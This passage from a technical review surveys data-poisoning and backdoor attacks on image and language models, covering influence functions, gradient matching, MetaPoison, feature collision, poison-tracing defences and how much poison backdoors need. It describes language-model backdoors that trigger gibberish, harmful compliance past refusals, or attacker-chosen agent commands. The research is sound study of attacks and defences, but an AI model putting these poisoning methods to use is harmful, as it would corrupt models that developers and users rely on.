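Koh and Liang attacked an Inception network that distinguished dogs from fish. The network had already been trained on other images, and only its top layer learned from the 1,800 training photographs. It classified 591 of 600 test images correctly, and Koh and Liang attacked each of the 591 separately. Altering one training image (0.06% of the training set) flipped the prediction for 57% of them, altering two flipped 77%, and altering ten (0.6%) flipped all but one. In another test, altering a single training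 image flipped the predictions for 16 of 30 photographs of Koh's dog.

These figures come from conditions that suit the attacker. With a fixed feature extractor, training the top layer is a logistic regression, for which influence functions are accurate. The attacker also knew the whole training set and could retrain at every round. The changes to each picture were so small that rounding its pixel values to the usual 8 bits removed them, so they were invisible, but saving the picture in an ordinary 8-bit file would erase them. The experiment shows how sensitive a fine-tuned model can be to one training example, not how an attacker would poison a model in practice.

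The alterations moved the images' pixels by less than 1% of the typical distance between a training image and the centre of its class, but moved their features in the network by about that whole distance. The most useful image to alter was often an ambiguous one. For example, the model was less confident about a photograph containing both a dog and a fish than about any other training image, so the photograph's loss gradient was already large.

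Later attempts to apply the method to language models have been less successful. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) describes Infusion, an attack by Rosser and colleagues that uses influence functions to choose and alter training examples. Infusion changed behaviour reliably only in image models, and its effects on transformers and language models weakened as training continued.

### Tracing poison and predicting which targets are vulnerable

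An investigator can use the same formulas to look for the training examples behind a suspicious answer, but results for large language models have been uneven. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on data that included backdoor examples. On average, only 5 to 7 of the 100 examples that TracIn ranked as most influential on a triggered answer were poisoned. Influence functions did no better. A third method compares the models' internal representations and the gradients with respect to them, and nearly all of its top 100 examples were poisoned. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) also found that influence-based methods struggled to retrieve the planted images behind a backdoored prediction, even though the backdoor worked almost every time.

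The 2026 experiments by Li and colleagues suggest that part of the trouble comes from the choice of loss. They gave an 8-billion-parameter model a backdoor that produced wrong answers to science questions. Each response contained an answer and an explanation, and the usual loss averages over every word of both. With that loss, TracIn scored 0.48 on a measure of ranking quality where a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scored about 0.1. When they tracked only the model's raw score for the wrong answer, TracIn reached 0.87. Removing the top-ranked 10% of the training data and retraining then cut the backdoor's success rate from 81% to about 5%. A method that also used the raw score, but compared gradients once on the finished model instead of summing them over training, reached 0.22.

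Tracing the effect of whole minibatches is harder than tracing that of single examples. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (2025) reports a method that estimates how each training step affects the final model. The method clearly separated poisoned batches from clean ones when no batch mixed the two kinds of data. The clear separation disappeared when every batch contained both, as expected from the decomposition, because such a method measures only the sum of the clean and poisoned pulls.

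Some defenders use influence to shortlist suspect examples, then use another check to decide which are poisoned. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) ranks the training pairs of a text-summarisation model by the size of their influence on 1,000 clean documents, then examines the meaning of the top 20%. Ranking by influence alone would also pick out unusual but unpoisoned examples, which tend to have large gradients too.

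Gradients can also help predict, before any attack, which targets are easy to poison. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) start from a model trained on clean data and take a single gradient step that lowers the adversarial loss. They define a target's poisoning distance as the smallest step size at which the model gives the adversarial label. In their gradient matching experiments on CIFAR-10, for eight of the ten target classes, the least successful adversarial label had a longer average distance than the most successful one.

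An attack's success depends heavily on which image it targets. In 900 attacks on pictures of planes, the average success rate was 79%, but 59% of the attacks succeeded in all eight training runs and 17% succeeded in fewer than 40% of the runs. Xu and colleagues trained 100 models on clean data and recorded how consistently each test image received its correct label during training. Attacks on the 50 most consistently classified planes succeeded 47% of the time, compared with 94% for the 50 least consistent. Poisoning probably does not explain the whole gap, because clean models already misclassify some of the inconsistent images. The measure is much better at separating extremes than at ranking ordinary images. In a random sample of 200 targets from one class, its correlation with success was only −0.14.

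A clean model's final confidence did not reliably predict how easily an image could be poisoned. In one comparison, a group of plane images classified with an average confidence of 0.9999 was easier to poison than a group with 0.9985. The model may take many training epochs to settle on an image's label, and its final confidence does not reflect this.

### Where the first-order account fails

The expansion leaves out terms that grow faster than the step size. The first omitted term is (η²/2) gᵀ(∇²A)g, where ∇²A is the matrix of second derivatives of the adversarial loss. Doubling the learning rate doubles the first-order change but quadruples this term, so where the loss is curved, a large step can change it by a different amount than the first-order term predicts, or even raise it when that term is negative. In their clothing experiment, Li and colleagues found that the first-order ranking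 of examples grew less accurate as they increased the step size. The ranking by raw score stayed accurate because the score in logistic regression is a linear function of the parameters and so has no curvature.

First-order estimates can also be inaccurate for groups of examples. Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, note that removing a group can move the parameters so far that adding up first-order effects gives only a loose estimate. Including second-order terms brought their estimates closer to the true effects in linear models. Because poisoned examples always act as a group, *TraceGuard* writes the attack's effect as the poisoned share times the sum of first-order contributions, plus a remainder for interactions and errors. Its argument that successful poison must have a strong combined influence assumes that the remainder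 is too small to produce the attack by itself, which may not hold for every attack on a deep network.

Gradients change direction as training proceeds. In the worked example the poison lost its effect, but poison can also become more effective. Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, searched 500 poisoned images for the smallest subset that could make an attack succeed on its own. For gradient matching against a network trained from scratch, that subset contained only about 8% of the images. During training, the gradients of these effective images moved away from those of their own class and towards the target's. A calculation at one setting of the parameters would miss this change, and would attribute to the whole group an average effect that only a few of the images produce.

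Clean examples close to the target can also oppose the poison more strongly as it takes effect. Suppose the worked example has another clean point, (1, 0.8) with label +1. At parameters (4, 0) the model fits it well, and the factor in its gradient is only 0.018. By the time the second parameter has fallen to −4, where the target's predicted label is about to change, that factor is 0.31, or 17 times as large. Changing the prediction for the target also changes the predictions for nearby clean examples, so their loss rises and their gradients increasingly oppose the change. The first-order account misses this because it treats a as a constant. Koh and Liang observed that their attack worked by pushing training images in directions where the data vary little, and they expected it to become harder as the number of training examples grew. More data would leave fewer such directions and make it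 more likely that some clean image lies close to the target.

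## How are poisoned examples made to produce the gradient an attacker wants?

Researchers have approximated the two-level problem by differentiating through a whole training run, looking two training steps ahead, comparing features instead of simulating training, or matching a single gradient.

### Differentiating back through training

If the victim trains by T steps of gradient descent, a planted image x affects the final parameters θ_T through every step. The chain rule adds up these effects, starting from the end. Let u be the gradient of the attacker's loss at θ_T, and let r start at zero. For each step t, from the last to the first:

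r ← r − η (∂∇L(θₜ)/∂x)ᵀ u

u ← u − η ∇²L(θₜ) u

The first line adds the image's influence through step t, and the second carries u back to the previous step. At the end, r is the derivative of the attacker's loss with respect to each pixel of the planted image.

This calculation needs the parameters from every step, and storing them all takes too much memory for a large network. Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017) avoid storing them in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* by running training in reverse, recovering each earlier set of parameters by adding back the step that gradient descent subtracted. Previous attacks solved the equations that hold at an exact minimum. For a model with p parameters, doing that directly takes time proportional to p³ and memory proportional to p². Back-gradient optimisation takes time proportional to the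 number of training steps, T, and the attacker can stop the simulated training early.

The tests used small models, and the attacker chose the labels. With 100 clean training examples and about 15% poison, error rose to as much as 30% for two linear spam filters and to 25% for a network with ten hidden neurons. In another test, a logistic regression model misclassified about 20% of handwritten eights before the attack. Adding less than 4% poison, designed to make the model classify eights as threes, raised this to about 50%.

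According to *MetaPoison*, the method of differentiating back through training did not carry over to deep networks. It is still used for simpler models, and *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) uses it to poison models that predict a number instead of a class.

### Looking two steps ahead

In *MetaPoison*, the attacker copies a partly trained surrogate model, takes two SGD steps on data that include the poison, and measures the adversarial loss. The attacker then differentiates back through those two steps to find how to adjust the poison's pixels. Earlier, Muñoz-González and colleagues had differentiated through 60 to 200 training steps.

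Two steps can be enough because, under mild conditions, the approximation error falls exponentially with the number of steps, while each further step adds numerical error. A longer calculation can also be too specific, because an exact derivative for one training run would fit the poison to initial weights and a data order that the victim will not repeat.

Even with two steps, poison computed on a single surrogate network overfitted to that network at that epoch and failed on new networks. The attack therefore averages over 24 surrogates, each at a different epoch. Between adjustments to the poison, every surrogate trains for another epoch, and any surrogate that finishes training restarts from new random weights.

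With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the attack succeeded in 40–90% of trials, depending on the network and the pair of classes. Making 500 poisoned images took about six hours on one graphics processor (GPU). The attacker could change individual pixels and also shift an image's colours slightly. The victims did not augment their data by default.

Because the attacker optimises the adversarial loss directly, the poisoned examples don't need to have the adversarial label. In one experiment, altered pictures of birds made all 20 victim models misclassify a target bird. The attack took poisoned images making up 10% of the training set, which in CIFAR-10 is as many images as the whole bird class.

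### Colliding with the target in feature space

Feature collision, from *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018), does not follow training at all. For a starting photograph b, the attacker looks for the image x that minimises

‖φ(x) − φ(x*)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

The first term pulls the features of x towards those of the target x*. The second keeps x close to the original photograph, and β balances the two terms.

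In a perfect feature collision, the poison and the target have identical features, so the final layer gives them the same probabilities. Because the poison also has the adversarial label, its gradient in that layer equals the gradient the target would produce with that label, whatever the layer's current weights. If the victim trains only the final layer, the two gradients match exactly at every step.

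Because the match depends on the victim using the same feature extractor, *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) computes the distance over several extractors, normalised so that none of them dominates. Its convex polytope attack surrounds the target with poisoned images. *Bullseye Polytope* (Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues, 2020) moves the centre of the poisoned images close to the target, so that the attack can still work if the victim's features differ slightly. The attack raised the success rate by 26.75% over the previous best attack when the victim fine-tuned the whole network, and it ran 12 times faster. The paper also computes poison from several photographs of the same object, for example from different angles. Without any extra poison, this raised success on unseen photographs of the object by more than 16%, which partly answers the objection that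 a new photograph of the target will differ from the one used to compute the poison.

Recent tests confirm the advantage of centring. In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) gave the attacker the victim's feature extractor and 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images. Feature collision succeeded in 15–35% of 20 trials, depending on how much the attacker could change each pixel, and Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 95–100%.

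### Matching a single gradient

An attacker who looks only one small step ahead can use the first-order expansion. The poison then affects the adversarial loss only through the dot product ∇A · g_p, which the attacker can raise at fixed parameters without simulating any training. Gradient matching does this, but removes the lengths of the two gradients. Geiping and colleagues minimise

𝓑(Δ, θ) = 1 − (∇A · G) / (‖∇A‖ ‖G‖)

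where G is the sum of the loss gradients of the P poisoned images. The fraction is the alignment, so 𝓑 is 0 when the two gradients point the same way, 1 when they are perpendicular and 2 when they are opposed.

The attacker takes a network trained on clean data, keeps its parameters fixed and computes the adversarial gradient once. The poison starts as correctly labelled images from the adversarial class with small random changes. The attacker repeatedly adjusts the pixels to lower 𝓑 and cuts back any change that exceeds the cap. The attacker runs several such searches from different starting points and keeps the result with the lowest 𝓑. Unlike the feature collision objective, this objective covers the parameters of every layer.

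Matching the full gradient, including its length, would be a stronger condition, but no poison could meet it throughout training, because gradient lengths vary enormously between stages. A trained surrogate, for example, gives the adversarial label a probability near zero for the target, so the adversarial gradient is long. It already classifies most speed-limit signs correctly, so their gradients are short, and small pixel changes may not lengthen them enough. The direction is easier to match, and it determines whether a small step lowers the adversarial loss. In a test on ResNet-18, matching direction succeeded in 91% of trials, while minimising the distance between the full gradients succeeded in 61%. Minimising the distance did better only in very thin networks, with less than a quarter of the usual width.

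It is more surprising that one surrogate is enough, since *MetaPoison* worked badly with only one. Matching the gradient at one parameter setting doesn't guarantee a match at others. Geiping and colleagues point out that without a cap on pixel changes, the poison could become the target image itself, and its gradient would match everywhere. (The same kind of calculation can reconstruct a private training image from its gradient.) A capped poison can only approximate this, so experiments are needed to show whether it works on other networks. The surrogate need not be fully trained. With a cap of 16 on the 0–255 pixel scale, 20 epochs of training could be enough, although with a cap of 8, more training made the attack stronger.

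### What the convergence proof assumes

The theoretical case for gradient matching is a proposition about a victim that trains by full gradient descent with step size α. Let c be the alignment between the adversarial gradient and the gradient of the whole training loss L. Let M limit how fast ∇A can change: moving the parameters by some distance changes ∇A by at most M times that distance. Then

A(θ − α∇L) ≤ A(θ) − αc‖∇A‖‖∇L‖ + α²M‖∇L‖²

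The adversarial loss therefore falls at any step where

αM < c‖∇A‖/‖∇L‖

(The printed proposition inverts the ratio of lengths, but this version follows from the proof.) According to the second part, if c eventually stays above a fixed positive number, ∇A shrinks to zero, so training approaches a stationary point of the adversarial loss.

The proposition assumes most of what the attacker needs to achieve. Its c refers to the full training gradient, which in the CIFAR-10 case comes from 99% clean data, while the attacker optimises only the alignment of the poisoned images. Even if those images match the desired gradient perfectly, c is still negative when the clean data's opposing contribution is larger, which is the same break-even condition as before.

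A small c also makes the step-size condition strict. If the two gradients are equally long and c is 0.01, αM must be below 0.01. The condition relaxes late in training if the training gradient shrinks while the adversarial gradient stays long. M is unknown for a real network, and Geiping and colleagues set αM to about 1 when they evaluated the condition during training. Real victims also train on minibatches, so individual steps can raise the adversarial loss even when a step using the full gradient would lower it.

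The second part needs a further assumption, because training can stop while the adversarial loss still has a nonzero gradient. For example, suppose a model with one parameter θ has training loss θ²/2 and adversarial loss log(1 + exp(θ)), and starts at θ = 1 with a learning rate of 0.1. Both slopes are positive whenever θ is above zero, so c is always 1 and every step meets the condition. But training converges to θ = 0, where the adversarial loss has a slope of ½ and the adversarial label has a probability of only 50%. The proof fails in such cases because it treats every step as if it were as long as the condition allows. Even a stationary point of the adversarial loss need not have a low loss, since the gradient is also zero at a maximum or a saddle point.

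The strongest assumption is that alignment lasts throughout training, even though the attacker optimises it at only one parameter setting. In the ResNet-18 runs, the average alignment stayed positive throughout poisoned training but not throughout clean training. Each epoch's average includes minibatches with at most one poisoned image, so its sign matters more than its size. These measurements are better evidence for the attack than the proposition is, because they concern the whole minibatch gradient and cover parameters that the attacker never saw.

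### Results against networks trained from scratch

For their main CIFAR-10 experiments, Geiping and colleagues drew ten random combinations of a target, an adversarial class and 500 images to poison, which is 1% of the training set. They trained eight new networks on each poisoned dataset and counted a success only when the network gave the target the adversarial label. To compare objectives fairly, they used the feature-collision and Bullseye Polytope objectives in their own attack procedure and ran *MetaPoison* with its original code.

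| Method | Six-layer network, cap 32 | ResNet-18, cap 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | 86% | 90% |
| Bullseye Polytope objective | 79% | 3.75% |
| Feature collision objective | 53% | 1.25% |
| *MetaPoison* | 35% (cap 16) | 42.5% |

The feature-based objectives come close to gradient matching on the shallow network but almost never work on the deeper one. *MetaPoison*'s result on ResNet-18 is lower than most of those in its own paper, which used different networks and allowed colour changes. Rivalry is unlikely to explain the lower result, since all five people who wrote *MetaPoison* also worked on gradient matching.

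The poisoned networks' accuracy on ordinary images differed from that of clean networks by around 0.1 percentage points. Removing outliers did not help much. When 2,000 of the 5,000 images in a class were poisoned, discarding the 500 most unusual ones caught 248 poisoned images, compared with 200 expected by chance. Differentially private training, which adds noise to the gradients, reduced the attack's success but also greatly reduced accuracy.

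The first version of the attack succeeded 100% of the time when the victim trained on unaltered images, but only 32.5% of the time when the victim augmented them with random crops and mirroring. The attacker can counter this by applying random crops and mirroring while computing the poison and differentiating through them, which raised success to 91%. *MetaPoison*'s poison lost less effectiveness when the victim used augmentation, even though its surrogate models had trained without it.

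One set of poisoned images can attack several targets, but the success rate per target falls as targets are added. With 500 poisoned images, it fell from 90% for one target to 36% for four. With 2,000 poisoned images and 16 targets, it was 18%.

ImageNet, with more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, was the main test of scale. Poisoning 0.05% of the images with a cap of 8 fooled a newly trained ResNet-18 in 80% of cases. That is eight cases out of ten, because each poisoned dataset had only one victim. All the poisoned images came from the adversarial class, so poisoning 0.05% of the dataset alters about half of that class, and poisoning 0.1% alters roughly all of it.

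The attack can still succeed if the victim collects only some of the poisoned examples. When Geiping and colleagues randomly removed half of the ImageNet training data, both clean and poisoned, the attack succeeded in all five runs. When they removed 70%, it succeeded in three of five.

Computing the ImageNet poison with a network that anyone can download took less than four GPU-hours. The estimate for doing the same with *MetaPoison* is more than 500 GPU-days.

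### When the surrogate differs from the victim

These results assume that the attacker knows the victim's architecture. The benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues tests attacks when the attacker doesn't know it, using 100 fixed scenarios, a poisoned share of 1% and a cap of 8. When the victim was trained from scratch, four earlier attacks had succeeded in at most 4% of the benchmark's trials on any network. Gradient matching did much better, but poison made on ResNet-18 worked poorly on VGG11, an older design.

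| Surrogates | Victim: ResNet-18 | Victim: MobileNet-V2 | Victim: VGG11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-18 | 45% | 36% | 8% |
| Four ResNet-18s | 55% | 37% | 7% |
| Two of each architecture | 49% | 38% | 35% |

Adding more surrogates of the same kind did not improve the attack on VGG11, but including VGG11 among the surrogates did. An attacker therefore needs only one surrogate if it resembles the victim model, but needs a mix of architectures if unsure which one the victim uses.

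Poison can also transfer better in one direction than the other between two models. In *MetaPoison*'s tests, poison made on a ResNet succeeded on two other architectures more than 70% of the time, but poison made on VGG13 worked much less well on the ResNet. Muñoz-González and colleagues had seen a similar asymmetry in small models. Poison made on a linear classifier noticeably harmed a neural network, but poison made on the network harmed linear classifiers much less.

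Attacks have also been tested outside the laboratory on Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trained models on uploaded data without revealing how. *MetaPoison* succeeded there more than 15% of the time with 0.5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned. Geiping and colleagues uploaded a poisoned ImageNet with a larger cap of 32 and trained five models for one target. The adversarial label was among the top five predictions of all five models, but was the top prediction of only one.

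The surrogate's training method matters as well as its architecture. In *Assessing Vulnerabilities of Adversarial Learning Algorithm through Poisoning Attacks*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2023) attacked victims that used adversarial training, in which the trainer alters each image to raise its loss before the model learns from it. Standard gradient matching never succeeded against an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, even with 4% of the data poisoned and a cap of 16. An adapted attack, which used an adversarially trained surrogate and an objective suited to that training, succeeded in 62.5% of trials. Against ordinarily trained victims, the standard attack succeeded in 95% of trials and the adapted one in 40%. Neither attack changed an adversarially trained VGG-11's prediction for the unaltered target.

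### Tests in 2025 and 2026

Gradient matching still works against ResNet-18 trained from scratch. Han and colleagues tested the method with 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images and no defence. It succeeded in 15 of 20 trials with a cap of 8, 19 with a cap of 16 and all 20 with a cap of 22. The 75% success rate with a cap of 8 is well above the 45% in the 2020 benchmark, but 20 trials leave a wide margin of error.

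The choice of target can make an attack look much stronger or weaker, as Xu and colleagues showed for planes. They found an even larger gap on another architecture, VGG-13. Attacks on the images that clean models classified most consistently succeeded in 9% of trials with one adversarial label and 22% with another. Attacks on the least consistent images always succeeded with both labels, though clean models may already misclassify some of these images. Bullseye Polytope never succeeded on the most consistent group when the victim was trained from scratch. Xu and colleagues gave the attacker the victim's architecture, data and training procedure because attacks that rely on surrogate models are much weaker.

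*Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026) extends gradient matching from image classifiers to language models, as part of an attack meant to extract private training data. The attacker wants to raise the model's loss on a certain text after a certain prompt, but ordinary training only lowers the loss on the examples it uses. So the attacker searches for a different prompt to pair with the same text, so that training on the pair makes the text less likely after the original prompt. The search uses a surrogate model with the victim's architecture.

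*Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (Hu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) applies the idea to world models, which predict what will happen after each action so that a robot or other agent can plan. The attacker first finds a harmful world model that stays close to the accurate one, then alters some of the recorded outcomes in the fine-tuning data so that the training gradient points towards the harmful model. The objective is again a cosine, with a penalty that keeps the altered outcomes within the model's normal range of error.

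In the main tests, the attacker could alter 10% of 5,000 recorded transitions and knew the victim's starting weights. Fine-tuning starts from those weights, so matching the gradient at that one setting is more reasonable than it is for training from scratch. The damage was still mostly moderate. The average score of a simulated walking humanoid fell from 868 to 775, and that of a running dog from 637 to 478. Installing the harmful models directly would have reduced these scores to 307 and 270, so the poisoned data achieved only part of the intended change.

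Gradient matching did more damage than random alterations in 10 of 12 tasks, though sometimes by less than the variation between runs. It did less damage in the other two. In one of these, where a robot arm pushes an object, random changes reduced the score from 1,784 to 1,476, while gradient matching reduced it only to 1,641. These settings favoured stealth, and the attack generally did more damage when Hu and colleagues relaxed the stealth penalty. The attacker also chose harmful models for the damage they would do, without checking whether the available training examples could produce the required gradients, so some were harder to reach through data than others.

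## Does success depend on the share of poisoned data or on its amount?

Suppose 500 poisoned images are enough for an attack to succeed on a training set of 50,000. If the training set were a hundred times as large, the attacker would need 50,000 poisoned images if success depends on the poisoned share, λ = P/N, but still only 500 if it depends on the amount, P. In the second case, collecting more data does not protect the victim. It may even help the attacker, because a larger training set draws on more sources where someone can plant an example.

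### What adding clean data changes

Adding clean data does not shrink the total poisoned weight per epoch, P/B, but the clean weights add up to (N − P)/B, and their total pull against the poison may grow. With a for the average clean pull, b for the average poisoned pull, and both constant for an epoch, the epoch lowers the adversarial loss when

P b > (N − P) a

If b is 99 times a, an attacker needs just over 500 poisoned examples in a training set of 50,000. Suppose the victim then adds clean examples until the set holds 5 million. If the new examples oppose the poison as strongly as the old ones did, a stays the same and the attacker needs 50,000 poisoned examples. If the new examples have no effect on the adversarial loss, the right-hand side stays the same and about 500 are still enough.

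Success can therefore depend on both the share and the amount of poisoned data, and the share matters more when the added clean data counteract the attack more strongly. The success of a backdoor should depend mostly on the amount, because clean data almost never contain the trigger, so the model can learn it as an exception without getting ordinary examples wrong. Attacking a single target without a trigger is harder, because a larger collection of road photographs will contain more stop signs that look like the target.

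### Backdoors in language models

Researchers studying poisoned pretraining, the first and longest stage of a language model's training, used to assume that the attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) fixed the number of poisoned documents instead. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double that amount. The training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, and each contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They ran every combination three times, training 72 models in total.

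The backdoor was meant to make a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured its effect by perplexity, which is high when text is improbable, and counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a success. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 or 500 the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size.

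The 250 poisoned documents contained 420,000 tokens. This was 0.00016% of the largest model's training data and 0.0035% of the data for the 600-million-parameter model trained on its standard 12 billion tokens. Poisoning 0.1% of the largest model's data would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length.

The timing of the backdoor also suggests that success depends on the amount of poisoned data. Because the poison was spread evenly, two models halfway through training had been trained on the same number of poisoned documents but very different amounts of clean text. The backdoor still appeared at similar stages of training, most consistently in the runs with 500 poisoned documents.

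These results rule out the possibility that the number of poisoned examples needed grows in proportion to the data, but it could still grow more slowly. The number was between 100 and 250 at every size, and it could have risen within that range. Model size also grew along with the data. Larger models can learn from fewer examples, which may have offset some of the dilution, as Souly and colleagues acknowledge. At a fixed model size, their pretraining data varied only fourfold. If the number needed grew with the square root of the dataset size, it would only double over that range and could still stay between 100 and 250.

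Souly and colleagues ran two further experiments that varied the data more widely at a fixed model size. In one, they resumed pretraining a 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The poisoned share ranged from 0.1% to 5%, but success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on and, to a lesser extent, on how densely they were packed into minibatches.

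In the other experiment, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available chat model, to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger followed the request. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed. GPT-3.5-turbo, fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service, showed the same pattern. The Llama models still refused harmful requests without the trigger.

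A hundredfold range is strong evidence, but the kind of clean data matters. For each poisoned example, Souly and colleagues included one harmful request without the trigger, paired with a refusal. All the other clean examples were harmless instructions. The hundredfold increase therefore came from examples with little bearing on harmful requests. Refusals oppose the poison more directly, but their number always matched the number of poisoned examples. In the inequality, a was probably close to zero for the added clean data.

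### More demanding behaviour and larger models

Gibberish is also an easy behaviour to teach. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to plant a backdoor that would make an agent, a model that acts by running commands on a computer, run a command of the attacker's choice, even after several later stages of training on clean data. They pretrained every model on 100 billion tokens and usually poisoned 0.1% of the tokens, about 500,000 documents.

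They also tested smaller amounts of poisoned data for one of their two triggers, using a model with 4 billion parameters. They counted a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts at it produced the command.

| Poisoned documents (approximate) | Poisoned share | Prompts on which the attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% |
| 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |

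Each row is a single training run, so the difference between the last two rows is probably noise. The 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish in the earlier study. An amount of text that is more than enough for one backdoor can therefore have very little effect for another. The table cannot show whether the share or the amount matters, because both fell together.

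The agent experiments show the effect of model size more clearly, because every model saw the same amount of clean and poisoned text. With the other trigger and 0.1% of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded on 13% of prompts at 0.6 billion parameters, 52% at 1.7 billion and 93% at 4 billion. If larger models are this much easier to poison with the same data, the constancy that Souly and colleagues found may be partly due to larger models offsetting the effect of larger datasets.

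### Image models

Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, had already found that attacks on models that learn from captioned pictures need nearly the same number of poisoned examples as the dataset grows. In contrastive learning, a model turns each picture and each caption into a list of numbers, and training makes the lists similar for pairs that belong together. The attacker pasted a small patch onto some pictures and gave them captions for another class.

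With 300 poisoned pairs, the backdoor was about equally strong in training sets of 50,000 and 3 million, although the poisoned share fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. With 75 pairs, it was just as strong in sets of up to a million, but weakened at two and three million. With enough poisoned pairs, the size of the dataset did not matter over the range tested, but how many were enough depended on that size. The backdoor from 300 pairs could also weaken in a still larger dataset.

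Carlini and Terzis trained for 30 epochs with minibatches of 1,024, so the P/B sum for 75 poisoned pairs was about 2.2 over the whole run, whatever the size of the dataset. This suggests that the extra clean data weakened the attack. The sum is only a rough guide here, because contrastive learning compares each pair with the others in its minibatch, so the clean and poisoned gradients do not separate exactly.

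To save compute, they measured how similar the model's representations of two patched images were, rather than how often it misclassified them. They trained eight models for each setting. By this measure, larger models were again easier to attack: the backdoor never worked at 1 million parameters, worked in some runs at 5 million, and always worked at 30 million.

Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the poisoned share at 1% and varied the number of training images. Success should have stayed level if it depended only on the share, and risen with the dataset if it depended only on the amount. They found no consistent trend across four attacks, two of which used no trigger. The curves for feature collision and convex polytope crossed, so which attack looked stronger depended on the size of the dataset. The differences between the attacks are hard to explain because the attacks used different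 networks and training procedures, but the results show that a percentage alone does not describe how much poisoned data an attacker needs.

### How strong must a trigger be?

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, ask how much stronger a trigger must become as the share of poisoned data falls. In their model, the two classes are clouds of points. The attacker adds the trigger to some points from one class by moving each a distance s in a fixed direction, then flips their labels. The distance s is the trigger's strength.

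A linear classifier learns a weight along the trigger direction that is roughly proportional to λs while the effect is small. When a test point carries the trigger, its score changes by that weight times s, which is proportional to λs². Keeping the effect constant therefore requires

s ∝ λ^(−1/2)

With a hundredth of the poisoned share, the attacker needs a trigger ten times as strong.

A neural network can also learn new features. Seddik and Seddik represent this with one extra term in the score, (β/2)(u · x)², where the direction u follows the trigger. The poison makes β proportional to λs², and the squared trigger at test time multiplies this by another s². The effect is now proportional to λs⁴, so

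s ∝ λ^(−1/4)

With a hundredth of the poisoned share, the trigger then needs to be only 3.2 times as strong. In both cases, accuracy on clean data changes only by an amount of order λ², so an accuracy check would give little warning.

Seddik and Seddik propose this as an explanation for the near-constant number of poisoned documents needed in language models, but it explains only part of the effect. With P fixed, λ falls in proportion to 1/N, and the required trigger strength still grows as N^(1/4). Going from 12 billion to 260 billion tokens, the trigger would have to be 2.2 times as strong, compared with 4.7 times under the linear law. Souly and colleagues did not strengthen the trigger for their larger datasets. At a fixed trigger strength, both laws imply that an attack needs a fixed share of poisoned data, which is the share hypothesis. The theory also assumes unlimited training data,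 so the number of poisoned examples is not a separate variable. A larger network might represent the same trigger more distinctly, which would raise the trigger's effective strength, but the theory has no variable for model size.

The measured exponents agreed with the predictions when about 0.5% to 18% of the whole training set was poisoned, thousands of times the share in the largest language model's training data. For the image datasets, Seddik and Seddik measured the exponents on artificial points with the same averages and covariances as the real images. In their comparison of full neural networks, those that learned features needed weaker triggers than those with frozen features at every share tested.

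### When a stronger trigger backfires

The two power laws assume that the trigger is equally strong in training and at test time. An attacker may be able to exaggerate it in the training images but have to use a small sticker on a real sign. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, therefore fix the test trigger and vary only the training trigger. They study linear models with about as many parameters as training examples. For a squared loss, leaving out constants, the weight that the model learns along the trigger direction is approximately

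λs/(1 + λs²)

This rises until s = 1/√λ and then falls. A small weight on the trigger is enough to fit examples with a very strong trigger, so a weaker trigger at test time has little effect.

At a share of 1%, the best training strength in this simplified formula is 10, which gives a weight of 0.05. Raising the strength to 100 reduces the weight to about 0.01. At a share of 0.01%, the best strength is 100, but the weight is only 0.005. Exaggerating the trigger in training can therefore make up for only part of the loss from a smaller share. If the test trigger is as strong as the training trigger, multiplying the formula by s gives λs²/(1 + λs²), which keeps rising with s. This agrees with the linear law of Seddik and Seddik.

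Flynn and colleagues saw the same peak in a ResNet-18 trained on two classes of CIFAR-10 with 5% of the data poisoned. They also found that triggers work best in directions where the clean data vary least, because the clean examples then counteract the trigger least.

### Can one poisoned example be enough?

In the extreme case, where the clean data do not use the trigger direction at all, a single poisoned example can plant a backdoor. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) proved this in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, and also proved that one example can plant a backdoor in other directions if its vector is long enough. Earlier proofs for one example assumed that the attacker knew all the training data, but these require only general facts, such as the number of examples, a limit R on their length and the training method.

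For a linear classifier, the proof weighs the poisoned pull against the clean one. Training minimises

½‖θ‖² + C Σᵢ ℓᵢ(θ)

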